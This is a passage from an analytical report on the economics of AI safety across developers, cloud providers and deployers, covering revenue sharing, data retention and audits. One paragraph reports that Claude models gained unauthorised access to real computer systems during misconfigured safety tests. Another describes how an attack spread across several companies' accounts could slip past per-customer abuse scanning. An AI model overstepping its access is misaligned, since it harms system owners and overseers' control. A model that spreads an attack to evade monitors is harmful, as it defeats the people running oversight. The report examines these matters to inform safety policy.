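No published figure separates the sales lost because of the data retention rules from those lost for other reasons. Three days after the launch, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 because of a US export control directive, so some early sales would have been lost under any data policy. In September, Anthropic changed the price and the data rules at the same time, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* counts both as gains for customers.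 New model prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). A customer who refused Fable could also stay with an older Claude model, in which case Anthropic kept at least part of the sale.

The retreat itself is better evidence that Anthropic saw a serious threat to sales, because it had called retention a safety necessity in June and by September was prepared to suspend it for eligible customers. Revenue sharing probably didn't cause the retreat, since the rule and the exemption covered direct customers as well as cloud customers. A developer that kept all its revenue would have faced the same pressure from OpenAI and lost more from each customer who left. However, AWS did share the loss on Bedrock sales from a safeguard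 it had not chosen.

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which began an early rollout in November 2026. Customers still keep 30 days of prompts and outputs, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, would scan the data occasionally for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the data that triggered it.

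Anthropic provides the software for this safeguard without charge, and the customer pays the cloud provider for the storage, so the provider earns a little from the extra safety instead of losing money on it. Turow called the storage cost "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

The design shifts the job of acting on alerts to the customer. A bank has good reason to follow up an alert about stolen passwords, because it is the victim. It may be less eager to report that one of its own employees was misusing the model. Anthropic would know that an alert had gone out but not whether anyone at the bank had read it. If the software scans each customer's data separately, it could also miss a hacker who spreads an attack over stolen accounts at ten different companies. Anthropic might notice ten alerts at once, if each part of the attack looked suspicious enough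 to trigger one.

Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no stored data. AWS offers this through the end of 2026. By Anthropic's reasoning, this leaves their traffic less protected against attacks that develop over many sessions.

### What partners learn about the developer's work

A cloud provider or deployer learns about a model's safety mainly from its system card, a report the developer publishes with the model that describes the developer's tests and their results. It can also learn from tests by government institutes or research groups, and a cloud provider or large deployer can run its own tests.

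All of these show how a model behaved in particular tests, but they reveal much less about how hard the developer worked. If a developer planned 40 tests, ran 30 and published those 30 results, a reader would probably never hear of the other ten. A claim that testers failed to break the safeguards means little unless the reader knows how long they tried and how skilled they were. A developer may also know of a weakness and release the model anyway because fixing it would take too long. Its partners would find out if it chose to tell them or if somebody exploited the weakness.

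Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that these happened during badly configured safety tests going back to April. A deployer that relied on public documents would not have known about the earliest one for at least three months. Anthropic itself may not have learned of it much sooner.

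A cloud provider can ask a developer for more information about its safety work than the public gets. It can send engineers or demand a joint review before release, though the joint review that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on failed for GPT-4. Even a partner with people on site may miss a safeguard that has stopped working. Anthropic warns investors that its safeguards could be circumvented, become outdated or be disabled by accident, according to NDTV Profit.

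Companies also describe their safety work differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the dangers of AI and how much the company is willing to give up to avoid them, so that it sounds like a normal company. If he is right, a partner cannot take the prospectus's account of Anthropic's safety work at face value. Material written for anxious customers is likely to have the opposite bias.

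### Spending on safety

No frontier developer appears to publish an audited figure for its safety spending. The known accounts of Anthropic's finances separate research and development from sales and marketing, but do not split research into safety and capability work. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check, for example, whether OpenAI's safety budget changed after it renegotiated its revenue share with Microsoft in April 2026.

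Publishing a figure for safety spending would be of limited help, because much safety work also has a commercial purpose. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer that spent $100 million on such training could count all of it as safety spending, or none, and could double its reported safety budget by changing the definition. The budget would also leave out any revenue lost by delaying a release.

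A narrower figure would be harder to manipulate. If a developer reported how many hours independent testers spent on each model before release, and kept to the same definition, its partners could see when testing fell from 5,000 hours to 500, although they still would not know how good the testers were.

### Why few accidents are weak evidence

A clean record is weak evidence of safety work that partners cannot see. Suppose a careless company has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year and careful work would halve it to 1 percent. The chance of five years without an accident is then 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, for the careless company and 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, for the careful one. A partner that initially thought care and carelessness equally likely should, after five clean years, put the chance of care at 51 percent. It would take nearly 110 clean years to raise this to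 75 percent.

With the same numbers, paying for results is expensive. Suppose the careful work costs $2 million a year, or $10 million over the five years, and the partner offers a bonus for a clean record. Care raises the chance of winning the bonus by only 4.7 percentage points, so the bonus would have to exceed about $212 million for the work to pay for itself. The partner would also have to pay the bonus to a careless company nine times out of ten.

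An accident is more informative than a year without one. In this example, it would raise the partner's estimate of the chance of carelessness from 50 to 67 percent, but only after the harm has occurred. Real partners are in a worse position because they don't know the two accident rates. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a clean record from 2024 is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

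Smaller failures happen often enough to be counted. If a careful company's model gave 100 dangerous answers a month and a careless company's gave 200, a month or two of data would be enough to tell them apart, if both companies searched equally thoroughly. But a company that searches more thoroughly also finds more. Anthropic's estimate that rule-breaking customers brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue could reflect lax screening or good detection. A contract that penalised a developer for every case it reported would give the developer a reason to stop looking.

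### Outside checks

Outsiders who can inspect a developer's safety work can judge it without waiting for an accident. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as keeping the commitment to embedded evaluators but making any slowdown in development depend on the rest of the industry.

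Evaluators embedded at a developer could uncover much of what a system card leaves out. With access to meetings and internal records, they could notice that managers had cancelled a test or moved safety staff to a product launch. They could also learn which known weaknesses remained at release. A cloud provider or deployer would benefit only if the evaluators were allowed to publish their findings or share them with the developer's partners. Staff may also be more careful while evaluators are present.

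Anthropic also plans to have METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. METR could establish how the tests were set up and how long the errors went unnoticed. It would learn less about the tests that appeared to go well, because the review covers work that has already failed.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor who compares a developer's promises with its records could find a promised test that nobody ran or a serious finding that nobody acted on. The audit would reveal less about work that the developer never promised. A developer with ambitious written commitments might fail despite doing more than one that easily passes with modest commitments.

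California's registry of auditors can help a buyer find out who is qualified to audit and, if auditors have to declare their clients, who might have a conflict of interest. It would not in itself reveal any of a developer's hidden work. Buyers also can't see how carefully an auditor works, and an auditor who is paid by the developer and hopes to be hired again has a reason not to look too closely.

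Evaluators at Anthropic would not see how AWS's staff handle flagged Fable traffic, or whether a bank investigates its alerts. To check this work, the partners would need audit rights in their own contracts. They could also make payment depend on an auditor's certificate, which a court can verify more easily than the quality of the work.

The table sorts the main safety tasks by what a partner can enforce or see without outside help. Most tasks have parts in all three columns. The entries are judgements about typical contracts, and a partner with unusual access could see more.

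| Safety task | Enforceable | Seen but unenforceable | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training (developer) | A minimum score on an agreed test | How the released model behaves in use | Staff and computing time, known weaknesses left unfixed |
| Testing before release (developer) | Delivery of named test results by a set date | Whether the published tests look demanding | Tests not run, results left out |
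| Delaying a release (developer) | An agreed minimum testing period | Signs of haste before a launch | Warnings from staff that managers overruled |
| Protecting the weights (developer and cloud provider) | Encryption and regular security certificates | The general quality of the security team | Unrepaired flaws, thefts that nobody noticed |
| Screening customers (cloud provider or developer) | Collection of identity documents | The kinds of customers admitted | How carefully staff check the documents |
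| Monitoring for abuse (whoever runs the service) | Storage of traffic for 30 days | Whether the response to a known case was adequate | How closely reviewers read flagged traffic |
| Following up alerts (deployer or business customer) | A named contact and a deadline for replying | Whether the explanations are convincing | Whether anyone investigated |
| Approving outputs (deployer) | A recorded approval before each refund | Whether the limits on the product are sensible | Whether the employee read the output before approving it |

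## What economic theory predicts

A company that cannot specify a partner's safety work in a contract can still reward it with a share of the revenue that the work protects. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s, mostly for farms, franchises and teams of workers. Their best-known result is that when several partners divide the revenue, no division gives all of them enough reason to do their part. The resulting loss of safety depends on how the partners' work combines, and in one case there need not be any loss.

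### Holmström's theorem

Bengt Holmström proved the result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team that jointly earns a sum of money. Each member decides how hard to work and bears the cost of their own work. A contract can divide the money but cannot depend on anyone's effort.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills in Holmström's proof, lists the other premises. More effort by any member always raises the team's earnings, smoothly and without increasing returns. Each member cares only about its own pay and the cost of its own effort, and is indifferent to risk. The members divide exactly what the team earns, which economists call a balanced budget. Under these premises, no contract can sustain the efforts that would maximise the joint gain (the team's earnings minus everyone's costs), because at least one member would always do better by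 working less.

A company keeps spending on safety until another dollar of spending brings it less than a dollar. The developer and the deployer will each spend as much as would be best for the team only if each keeps all of every additional dollar its work brings in. They can't both do this, because they divide each additional dollar between them, so their marginal shares add up to 100 percent.

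Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only contracts in which pay changes smoothly with revenue. The full proof shows that setting a revenue target instead, with heavy penalties for missing it, fails too. Suppose revenue is $1 million below the level that would be best for the team. A court cannot tell who slacked, so the contract has to cut each company's pay by enough to deter it from slacking. At the best level of effort, producing the last $1 million of revenue costs a company almost $1 million, so a company that slacks saves almost that much. The cuts must therefore total almost $2 million. But only $1 million is missing, and since the companies divide all revenue between them, any further cut to one company's pay goes to the other.

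### A developer, a deployer and a cloud provider

Suppose a developer adds x units of safety and a deployer adds y. Each unit brings in $100 million of revenue from customers who would otherwise leave. The developer's work costs x² and the deployer's y², both in hundreds of millions of dollars, so half a unit costs $25 million and a full unit costs $100 million. Safety gets more expensive as a company adds more of it, because the company fixes the easy problems first.

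A single firm that owned both businesses would maximise x + y − x² − y². At the margin, x adds 1 to revenue and 2x to costs, so the firm would choose x = 0.5 and, by the same reasoning, y = 0.5. Total safety would be 1, revenue $100 million and the joint gain $50 million.

Now suppose the developer keeps a share d of revenue and the deployer keeps the rest. The developer gains d from each unit of safety and still pays 2x for the last bit of it, so it stops at x = d/2. The deployer stops at y = (1 − d)/2. The total is 0.5 for every split, which is half of what would be best for the two companies jointly. With an 80/20 split the developer provides 0.4 and the deployer 0.1, and with an even split each provides 0.25. Changing the split only moves safety work from one company to the other.

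If a cloud provider takes 20 percent of revenue and does no safety work, the developer and deployer share the remaining 80 percent, and total safety falls to 0.4 however they divide it. At a cut of 35 percent, the upper estimate for Claude in early 2026, it would fall to 0.325. The joint optimum stays at 1 in both cases. In this example, a provider can offset its 20 percent fee if it enlarges the market enough to make each unit of safety worth at least 25 percent more revenue.

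If the provider can also add safety, at the same cost and with the same effect as the others, the total returns to 0.5, because the shares of the companies that do the work again add up to 100 percent. But the optimum rises to 1.5, so the three companies achieve only a third of it. Two companies achieved half of their optimum, and ten would achieve a tenth.

### Fixed fees and outsiders

When only one party's effort matters, a fixed fee solves the incentive problem. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes an owner who in effect rents out the business. The person who runs it pays a set sum and keeps everything else, so they have every reason to work well, provided they are not averse to risk.

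When both parties' efforts matter, a fixed fee shifts underinvestment from one party to the other without removing it. If the deployer pays the developer a set sum and keeps all the revenue, the deployer invests 0.5 and the developer invests nothing. The reverse happens if the developer pays the deployer a set sum and keeps all the revenue, so total safety is again 0.5 in either case.

An outsider who does no safety work could solve the problem by keeping whatever revenue the companies do not receive. Holmström's paper gives this role to a "principal" who runs a scheme that does not balance the team's budget. Border gives a simple version. In the example, the outsider would collect all the revenue and pay each company $30 million if revenue reached $100 million, and nothing if it fell short. Half a unit of safety costs each company $25 million, so each would do the work and make $5 million.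 The outsider would keep $40 million and could pay the companies in advance for this role.

However, the outsider profits if the companies miss the target. If revenue came to $99 million, the outsider would keep all of it, so it could afford to bribe either company to do slightly less. The scheme also depends on each company trusting the other to do its part. A developer that expects the deployer to do nothing would have to spend $100 million to reach the target alone and would receive only $30 million, so it would do nothing too.

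An outsider could avoid the all-or-nothing target by paying each of the two companies the full revenue in return for a large fixed fee from both. Each company would then have a marginal share of 100 percent. But the outsider would collect one dollar and pay out two for each additional dollar of sales, so it would benefit from low sales. Cloud providers are poorly suited to be the outsider in either scheme, because they have their own safety work to do and customers to win. Nothing in the published terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships resembles such a scheme.

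Rasmusen (1987) argues in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that a scheme with an outsider no longer works in general when the members dislike risk. But such a team may be able to manage without an outsider by using what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when the result is poor. The team would have to choose the spared member by lot, since a member who knew in advance that they would be spared would gain from a bad result. Large companies probably don't dislike risk enough for this to matter much, and Microsoft and OpenAI seem unlikely to agree to draw lots for a year's revenue.

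### Why companies share revenue anyway

Even if every split of revenue and every fixed fee gives total safety of 0.5, some arrangements waste less money than others. Under a fixed fee, one company does all the work and spends $25 million. Under an even split, each company does half, and together they spend $12.5 million because each stops before the work gets expensive. The joint gain is $37.5 million with an even split, $33 million with an 80/20 split and $25 million with a fixed fee.

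The argument for sharing revenue applies when each party relies on effort by the other that it cannot enforce, a problem called two-sided moral hazard. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, showed that a simple percentage split can be the best contract available here. Their main application was franchising, in which a restaurant owner pays a chain a percentage of sales. The chain has to maintain the brand and the owner has to run the restaurant well, and either would make less effort if the other kept all the revenue.

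The best revenue split depends on whose safety work achieves more for its cost. Suppose x units of safety cost the developer 0.5x², while y units cost the deployer 2y². If the developer keeps a share d of the revenue, it provides d units of safety and the deployer provides (1 − d)/4. The joint gain is largest when the developer keeps 80 percent. The developer then provides 0.8 units and the deployer 0.05, for a total of 0.85, compared with an optimum of 1.25. In *Inter-Firm Contracts*, a survey of research on contracts between companies, Lafontaine and Slade (2010) give the general rule that a party's share should rise with the importance of its own effort and fall with the importance of its partner's.

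Here the safest contract would earn the companies less than the one they choose. If the developer kept all the revenue, it would invest 1 and the deployer nothing, raising total safety from 0.85 to 1. The companies would still reject this contract because their joint gain would fall from $52.5 million to $50 million. The developer's extra investment would bring in $20 million and cost $18 million, a net gain of $2 million. That would not make up for losing the deployer's investment, which brought in $5 million and cost only $0.5 million.

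The best share in this example doesn't depend on the size of the market. If each unit of safety protected ten times as much revenue, both companies would invest ten times as much and the best split would still be 80/20. This may explain why, as Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine note, real share contracts are often simple percentages that vary little between partners or over time. A developer with a thousand deployers could sensibly offer them all the same terms, as long as its own work matters about equally in each product.

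A flat percentage of sales is not always the best contract. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, point out that Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine's result requires the two parties' efforts to affect revenue only through a single combined quantity, such as x + y. Protecting a model's weights and checking a chatbot's refunds prevent different kinds of loss, so they do not combine neatly into one quantity. A contract that treated a stolen model differently from a wrong refund could therefore do better than a flat percentage.

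Carroll and Bolte defend the flat percentage because it guarantees one party a minimum based on what the other can earn. Suppose a deployer keeps a quarter of revenue and a developer three quarters. If the developer knows that the deployer can make at least $1,000, it can count on at least $3,000, before its own costs, without knowing anything about how the deployer works. In their simplest model, one party must first decide whether to supply a costly input, such as a round of testing before launch. The best contract leaves that party just enough to make the input worthwhile and gives the rest to its partner. Companies that know little about each other's safety work may find this guarantee more useful than a finely tuned contract.

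Companies can also combine a revenue share with other contract terms, such as limits on the retail price. Romano (1994), in *Double Moral Hazard and Resale Price Maintenance*, studied a wholesaler and a retailer that both make choices besides the price, such as how much effort to put in. Even under the best available contract, each ignores some of the effect of its choices on the other. Letting the wholesaler control the retail price can reduce this problem, and the wholesaler may want a minimum or a maximum price depending on the case. A minimum price for an AI product, for example, would raise the deployer's margin on each sale and therefore its reward for keeping customers. It would also drive some customers away, which would reduce the developer's reward.

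### When one company's work decides the outcome

In the example so far, each company's safety work adds to the other's. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares this case with two others that can arise when programmers and administrators share responsibility for a computer system. In one, security depends on whoever does the least, as when a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the other, it depends on whoever does the most, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

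AI supply chains contain all three cases. If a developer and a cloud provider both store a model's weights, a thief only has to steal the less protected copy. If both search for the same flaw before launch, one good search is enough. In Tsoy's framework, each company's extra safety training adds to the total.

To compare the cases, suppose that revenue is x + y when efforts add up, twice the smaller of x and y when the lowest effort determines the outcome, and the larger of x and y when the highest effort does. Costs are x² and y² as before. The table gives the resulting revenue in units of $100 million.

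| What safety depends on | Even split | Developer keeps 80% | Developer keeps 100% | Best for both companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of both efforts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The weakest effort | Up to 1 | Up to 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| The best effort | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the weakest-party case, where safety depends on whichever company makes the least effort, revenue sharing need not do any harm if the split is even. A company that slacks lowers the value of its partner's work as well as its own, and the total loss is large enough that bearing half of it is a sufficient deterrent. Holmström's theorem does not apply because more effort by one company alone no longer raises revenue. Varian similarly finds that identical parties reach the socially best level of security in the weakest-link case, however many there are. However, his model gives each party its own fixed benefit from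 a working system, whereas business partners have to divide one sum. An uneven split does great harm. When the developer keeps 80 percent of revenue, the deployer stops at an effort level of 0.2, and the developer has no reason to go further.

The figures for the weakest-party case are upper limits, because the companies can also settle at lower levels of effort. If each company expects the other to put in 0.1, neither gains by doing more. Varian shows that they avoid this outcome if one of them moves first and the other can see what it did. Under an even split, a developer that put in 0.5 could count on the deployer to match it. But the deployer would have to see the developer's actual effort, and much of that is hidden.

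In the best-party case, the optimal contract is the opposite. Two companies that search for the same flaw waste money, so one should do all the work, keep all the revenue and pay the other a fixed fee. Sharing revenue gives a worse result. Under an even split, total effort is half the optimum, and the companies may also disagree about who should do the work.

In the example with x and y, the developer invests d/2 whatever the deployer does, and it invests too little only because it keeps too small a share of what its own work earns. Varian's version of the additive case predicts a worse outcome. He assumes that each further bit of total effort adds less security than the last but costs the same. The party with the most to gain per dollar of cost then does all the work. A deployer that learned of better safety training at the developer would cut its own testing by an equal amount, or to zero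 if it was doing less than that.

In this version too, total effort is never higher when one party goes first than when both decide at once, and it may be lower, because the first party can do nothing and leave the work to the other. Varian concludes that the party with less to gain per dollar of cost should go first. In AI the developer usually goes first, since it trains the model before anyone builds on it. If the developer also has the most to gain from safety, as it may when one flaw affects thousands of products, this is the wrong order. The developer could release a thinly tested model and rely on worried deployers to do the remaining safety work.

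### Repeated dealings

The calculations above are for a single deal. Partners who expect to work together for years can also punish bad work by ending the relationship or by working less carefully themselves. Lafontaine and Slade report that companies settle most breaches informally and rarely go to court. In their account, partners may keep to an agreement without court enforcement because each expects to profit from continuing, or because others would hear of a breach and avoid whoever committed it.

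Suppose the developer and deployer split revenue evenly and choose how much to invest in safety each year. If both invest 0.5, each earns $25 million a year after its safety costs. If both follow their short-term interest and invest 0.25, each earns $18.75 million. A company that invests 0.25 while its partner still invests 0.5 earns $31.25 million that year. It therefore gains $6.25 million once, but loses $6.25 million in every later year if its partner responds by also cutting to 0.25. Ignoring interest, cutting investment is profitable only if the partnership has less than a 50 percent chance of surviving from one year to the next.

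The threshold rises when slacking takes longer to notice. If it takes three years, the annual chance of survival has to be at least about 80 percent to keep both companies careful. If the partner never finds out, no threat can deter a company from slacking.

An uneven revenue split makes cooperation harder. A deployer that keeps 20 percent would lose $5 million a year by investing 0.5 in safety, but would earn $9 million by investing the small amount that is best for it alone. To secure its cooperation, the developer would have to pay it more than $14 million a year on top of its share, and stop paying if the deployer invested less than agreed. The developer could afford this, since cooperation would raise its earnings from $24 million to $55 million before the payment.

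A known end date also weakens the threat. If both companies are certain they will part at the end of 2030, neither has anything to lose by slacking that year. Each can foresee this, so good behaviour in 2029 earns no reward in 2030. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the companies may never cooperate at all. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end in 2030, but the two companies may well renew the agreement, and Microsoft's shares in OpenAI have no end date.

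### Safety that this year's sales do not measure

All of these models treat safety as a company's only task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when people have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. Paying teachers by their students' test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Because a bonus for one task gives people a reason to spend less time on the others, the best bonus for the measured task can be small or zero. Holmström's lecture cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong financial rewards led some managers to sell phony accounts.

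A larger revenue share can reduce a developer's investment in safety when growth and safety compete for the same staff. For example, suppose a developer has 100 engineers and cannot hire more this year. If g of them work on growth, they add 20√g million dollars to this year's sales. The remaining s engineers work on safety and add 10√s million dollars to the value of the developer's reputation, which is not part of this year's sales and is not shared with anyone. A developer that keeps all its sales revenue would assign 80 engineers to growth and 20 to safety. One that keeps half would assign 50 to each, because growth is less profitable for it.

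This argument depends on a shortage of engineers. If the developer could hire as many as it wanted at the going wage, a larger share of sales would lead it to hire more people for growth, and the safety team would stay the same size. The argument is strongest for resources that money cannot quickly buy, such as experienced researchers, or computing power when demand exceeds supply. It is weaker for routine work that contractors can do, such as reviewing flagged conversations.

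The argument also holds only if a company has some reason to do safety work apart from its revenue share. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their job to some extent and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. For an AI company, the reason could be its long-term reputation or the convictions of its staff. A company without any such reason would do no unmeasured safety work, however small its revenue share.

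Work on one task can also make another easier, in which case Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus for the measured task goes up. For instance, logs that help engineers fix a slow product also help them find abuse. A bigger share of sales would then pay for better logs, which would make safety work easier too.

The effect of a sales incentive also depends on who owns the reputation at stake. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare employees, who look after somebody else's assets, with independent contractors, who own theirs. A contractor can safely have a strong incentive to sell because the contractor bears the loss if their own reputation is ruined, while an employee with the same incentive might ruin the employer's. By this reasoning, a developer can keep a large share of sales without neglecting its model's reputation, but a high commission is riskier when it goes to a reseller that could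 blame the developer for any scandal. AWS is in between, since customers harmed by a badly monitored model on Bedrock would probably blame both AWS and the developer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies that do not change anyone's share. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with the neglected task. A minimum testing period is one such restriction, because it removes the reward for rushing. An employer can also assign the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, for example by having someone who earns nothing from sales review flagged traffic. AWS could come close to this on Bedrock by not giving its reviewers sales targets.

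A larger share of revenue can also make a company take more risk. Ghatak (2000), in *Contract choice in agriculture with joint moral hazard in effort and risk*, modeled farmers who choose how hard to work and how risky a method to use. A farmer who pays a fixed rent keeps everything from a good harvest but cannot lose more than he owns, so he picks riskier methods than the landlord would like. A farmer on a fixed wage does not work hard enough. A developer that keeps all the revenue from an early launch but could not pay for a disaster is in a similar position to the farmer who pays a fixed rent.

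### When customers pay for safety

The opposing argument is that a larger share of revenue encourages investment in safety when customers consider safety in choosing products. A bank, for example, may refuse to buy a model that leaks data and pay more for one that doesn't. Safety work then increases sales, as other improvements do, and a company with a larger share of sales gains more from both.

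In the example of the 100 engineers, if the full effect of reputation appears in this year's sales, the developer assigns 20 engineers to safety whatever its revenue share, because a smaller share reduces the reward for both kinds of work equally. If it can also hire freely, a larger share leads it to hire more engineers for both. The example with x and y fits this opposing case because each unit of safety brings in revenue immediately.

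Which case applies depends on the safeguard. Customers can easily notice a chatbot that gives wrong refunds, and some will leave. They are less likely to notice that a developer cancelled a test for a rare failure. Some safeguards, such as Anthropic's storage of Fable prompts, may drive customers away. When they do, a developer with a smaller share of sales loses less by being careful, just as it does when it delays a release.

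### What the prediction depends on

Revenue sharing leads to too little safety, by the companies' own standards, only if three conditions hold. Safety work must raise the revenue they share, they must divide that revenue without an outsider to absorb a surplus or shortfall, and they must lack a lasting relationship in which each can see and punish bad work by the other. For every possible split to fall short, extra work by either company must also raise revenue when the other does no more. That condition fails in the weakest-party example, where an even split can reach the optimum but an 80/20 split cannot.

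The shortfall is also easy to fix as long as courts can enforce all but one company's work. If a contract could hold the deployer to its 0.5, the developer could pay it a fixed fee and keep all the revenue. The developer would then choose 0.5 as well, and total safety would reach the optimum of 1. In a chain of three companies, a contract would have to cover the work of two.

The basic problem exists even when each firm can tell how much work the other did. In the example, the developer knows its own x and sees total revenue, so it can work out the deployer's y exactly. This does not help it in court, because the deployer can claim that it was the developer who slacked, and the judge sees only the total. Hidden work makes the problem worse because it removes the threat to end the partnership.

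Better evidence can therefore help even if it reveals nothing new to the partner, as long as a court will accept it. By the criterion in Holmström's lecture, evidence is worth adding to a contract only if it carries information about effort that the existing measures lack. His example is burglary insurance. If a good lock makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes, the customer should bear a fixed part of any loss and the insurer should pay the rest. By the same logic, a contract might penalise a deployer for each data leak that better care could have prevented, but not base the penalty on the number of records lost unless care also affects that number. An auditor's finding that a company skipped its tests would easily meet Holmström's criterion, since revenue alone cannot show who was at fault.

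The theory compares revenue sharing with the best outcome the companies could imagine, which may be unreachable under any contract between them. It does not predict that they would do better under a fixed fee. In the basic example, a fixed fee produces the same total safety at twice the cost, and in the weakest-party case it produces none. But if efforts add up and one company's work is even slightly more productive, giving that company all the revenue produces more safety than sharing it. When one company's effort is enough, giving one company all the revenue produces more safety even if the two are equally productive.

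## Models built for AI supply chains

Economists developed the general theory mostly for partners who choose their effort at the same time. In an AI supply chain, the developer finishes the model first, and deployers then decide how much effort to add. Two economic models of safety investment assume this order but have different results when the developer invests less in safety. In one, the finished product becomes less safe, while in the other, deployers usually make up the difference at their own expense.

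### The fine-tuning game

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer and a deployer that improve a product in turn. The companies first agree on the developer's share of revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of performance, and the deployer sees the result and adds to it. In the paper's example, the developer keeps 80 percent of revenue and builds the model to a performance of 21. The deployer raises this to 25, which brings in revenue of 25, so the developer receives 20 and the deployer receives 5.

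If each company's costs rise with the square of what it contributes, the developer contributes d/2 and the deployer (1 − d)/2. These are the same amounts as in the earlier x and y example, where neither company went first. Going first makes no difference here because the deployer's cost depends only on what it adds, so a better model makes the deployer's next improvement neither cheaper nor less valuable. Both companies contribute at any share strictly between 0 and 100 percent, because the first small improvement costs almost nothing.

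If companies are equally efficient, total performance is 0.5 however they split the revenue, but only when costs rise with the square of each company's contribution. If costs rise with the cube, an even split gives a total of 0.82, and giving one company all the revenue gives 0.58. If they rise with the power 1.5, the totals are 0.22 and 0.44. So sharing revenue helps most when each company quickly runs out of cheap improvements, because two companies then have twice as many of them.

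Laufer and colleagues compare several rules for setting the share. If the companies choose the share that maximises their joint payoff, the developer gets c₁/(c₀ + c₁), where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvements are for the developer and the deployer, respectively. This gives the 80/20 split in the earlier example with unequal costs.

Even a developer that could dictate the terms would not always take all the revenue. If the deployer can make improvements at half the developer's cost, the developer does best by taking two thirds. It then earns a third more than it would if it kept all the revenue and the deployer did no work.

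When a model has many deployers, some may add nothing to it. Laufer and colleagues sort deployers into contributors, which improve the model; free riders, which sell it as it is; and abstainers, which don't use it. A deployer that can profitably sell the unimproved model will free ride if its share of the revenue from a first small improvement is less than the improvement's cost. Suppose a first round of tests costs $30,000 and protects $100,000 of revenue. A deployer will run the tests if it keeps 40 percent of that revenue, but not if it keeps 20 percent. When work has a substantial starting cost like this, a small change in the revenue split can therefore end a deployer's contribution.

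The 2023 game is about performance, which customers can see and will pay for. Applying it to safety requires assuming that customers will pay for safety too.

### When a weak safety floor backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, made that assumption and added a regulator. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, for the deployer's finished product, or for both. It announces the floors before the companies bargain over the share. If s₀ is the safety of the developer's model and s that of the finished product, the payoffs are:

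- developer: d·r·s − c₀·s₀²
- deployer: (1 − d)·r·s − c₁·(s − s₀)²

Let r be the revenue that one unit of safety brings in. Without floors, the developer chooses s₀ = d·r/(2c₀) and the deployer adds (1 − d)·r/(2c₁). If a floor requires more safety than that, the deployer adds just enough to meet it. If doing so would lose it money, the deployer drops out and neither company earns anything.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Each then receives 0.25 in revenue and bears a cost of 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

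Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the deployer and nothing from the developer. This floor is below what the companies already provide, but it lets the developer stop investing because the law obliges the deployer to provide the full 0.49. The deployer spends 0.2401 and receives 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of just 0.0049. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so its payoff rises by almost a third, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

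These figures assume an even split. In the paper's appendix, the companies bargain again once they know the floor and choose the share that gives them the highest joint payoff. The developer then keeps 87.75 percent, invests 0.245 and earns about 0.37, while the deployer earns nothing. Safety is again 0.49. A deployer seems unlikely to accept such terms without a side payment, but in the paper's simulations the backfiring also occurs under bargaining rules that treat the two companies more equally.

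| Rule | Developer invests | Safety of the product | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer, split stays even | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer, companies bargain again | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the product, even split | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

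A drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but other floors reduce safety more. With an even split, the developer gains by stopping work whenever half of the floor exceeds 0.1875, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A floor just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. Floors below that range change nothing, and floors above 0.5 raise safety.

By the same formulas, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer keeps 20 percent of revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if it keeps 80 percent. A badly chosen floor can do the most harm when the developer keeps most of the revenue, because without the floor the developer does most of the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split in which both companies get a share, some weak floor backfires.

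### Floors on both companies

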